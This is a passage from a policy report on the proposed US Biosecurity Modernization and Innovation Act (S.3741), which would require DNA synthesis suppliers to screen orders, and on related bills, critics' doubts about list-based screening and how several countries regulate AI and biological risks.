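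The bill would require the commerce department to write binding rules within a year. They would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to people in the United States, including resellers and foreign companies. A British supplier with American customers would therefore have to comply. The main provisions, in the U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), are:

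- Suppliers would screen orders against an official list of worrying sequences and verify who their customers are.
- Suppliers would send information about doubtful orders to a shared system, in a form that protects customers' privacy. This would let it detect someone who splits an order among several companies.
- Auditors would check suppliers, and testers would try to get past their screening at random intervals. A supplier that kept failing would lose its approved status.
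- Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.
- Anyone with federal funds could buy only from compliant suppliers.

Losing approval would probably hurt a large supplier more than the damages, because the supplier would lose every customer with a federal grant. The bill is also meant to limit the burden on ordinary scientists. Accredited universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless sequences would be exempt from customer checks. Like managed access to AI models, the faster reviews would favour established institutions, while new companies and independent laboratories would wait longer.

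S.3741 places no limits on AI models and doesn't mention open weights. Its sponsors describe screening as a "stopgap" while the government works out a wider biosecurity strategy. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the White House science office would review federal oversight, identify gaps and plan how to fix them. Computational biology would be an obvious gap to examine, given how the July research policy treats it, but the bill does not require this.

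Critics doubt that screening against a list can keep up with AI, for the reasons Microsoft's study showed. Teran reports this doubt among analysts, and it also appears in The Scientist's opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, though the article supports the bill. The bill partly addresses the concern by not specifying how suppliers must compare sequences and by requiring officials to update the rules at least every two years. It also directs NIST to develop models that predict what a sequence does, though none is dependable yet.

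A screening law also raises the question of who writes the list of sequences. In the policy brief *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to shape the rules. Commerce would consult industry experts on the sequences, and it needs to, because suppliers know the most about orders. Independent biologists and regular tests by outsiders would be the best protection against a list that favours the largest suppliers.

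The bill has unusually broad support for a new regulation. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed the June 2026 open letter alongside the heads of the largest AI companies, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the organisers.

### Progress in Congress

S.3741 has not passed despite broad support. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and as of 12 November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still urging Congress to act. A House bill with the same aim, H.R. 10197, was introduced only on 31 August and was referred to the energy and commerce committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). It is probably the bill from Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate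 on AI Biorisk* calls narrower than the Senate version.

A more modest bill, H.R. 3029, has made more progress. It would give NIST $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to develop screening standards with industry, universities and non-profits. It reached the Senate on 21 July after passing the House, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The standards would help both the new federal policy and any later law, but the bill would not require suppliers to screen.

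S.3741 and H.R. 10197 will lapse if they do not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge them into one bill and pass it early in the next Congress. That bill would cover every supplier selling to American or foreign customers, and NIST would test screening software against AI-designed sequences. California may act first. Its Assembly Bill 1864 sought similar rules within the state.

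American law alone would leave a large gap in screening, since China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins is more hopeful that the American market would influence foreign suppliers. A foreign supplier that wants American customers would have to screen their orders, and might find it simpler to screen everyone's. The effect would be weakest among suppliers that sell only in their own countries, which a buyer determined to avoid screening would look for.

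### Responses compared

New Zealand is also working on screening, according to Hopkins. Allied governments have been most willing to act on language models and DNA orders, where there are companies to regulate. The table groups their actions up to late 2026 and includes the UK for comparison.

| Type of response | Who has adopted or proposed it |
|---|---|
| Limits on language models | EU, including France, the Netherlands and Germany: legal duties for the most capable models, open or closed. South Korea: duties for the very largest models. United States: requests to companies about particular closed models. |
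| Limits on open biological tools | None known. |
| Limits on data | United States: stricter access for outside collaborators on federal work. UK: voluntary guidance for holders of genomic data. |
| Screening of DNA orders | United States: binding on federally funded scientists, with a wider law pending. EU: proposed in the Biotech Act. UK: voluntary. New Zealand: in preparation. |
| Testing of AI models | UK, United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore: public institutes that work mainly on general-purpose models. EU: testing by developers of the most capable models. |
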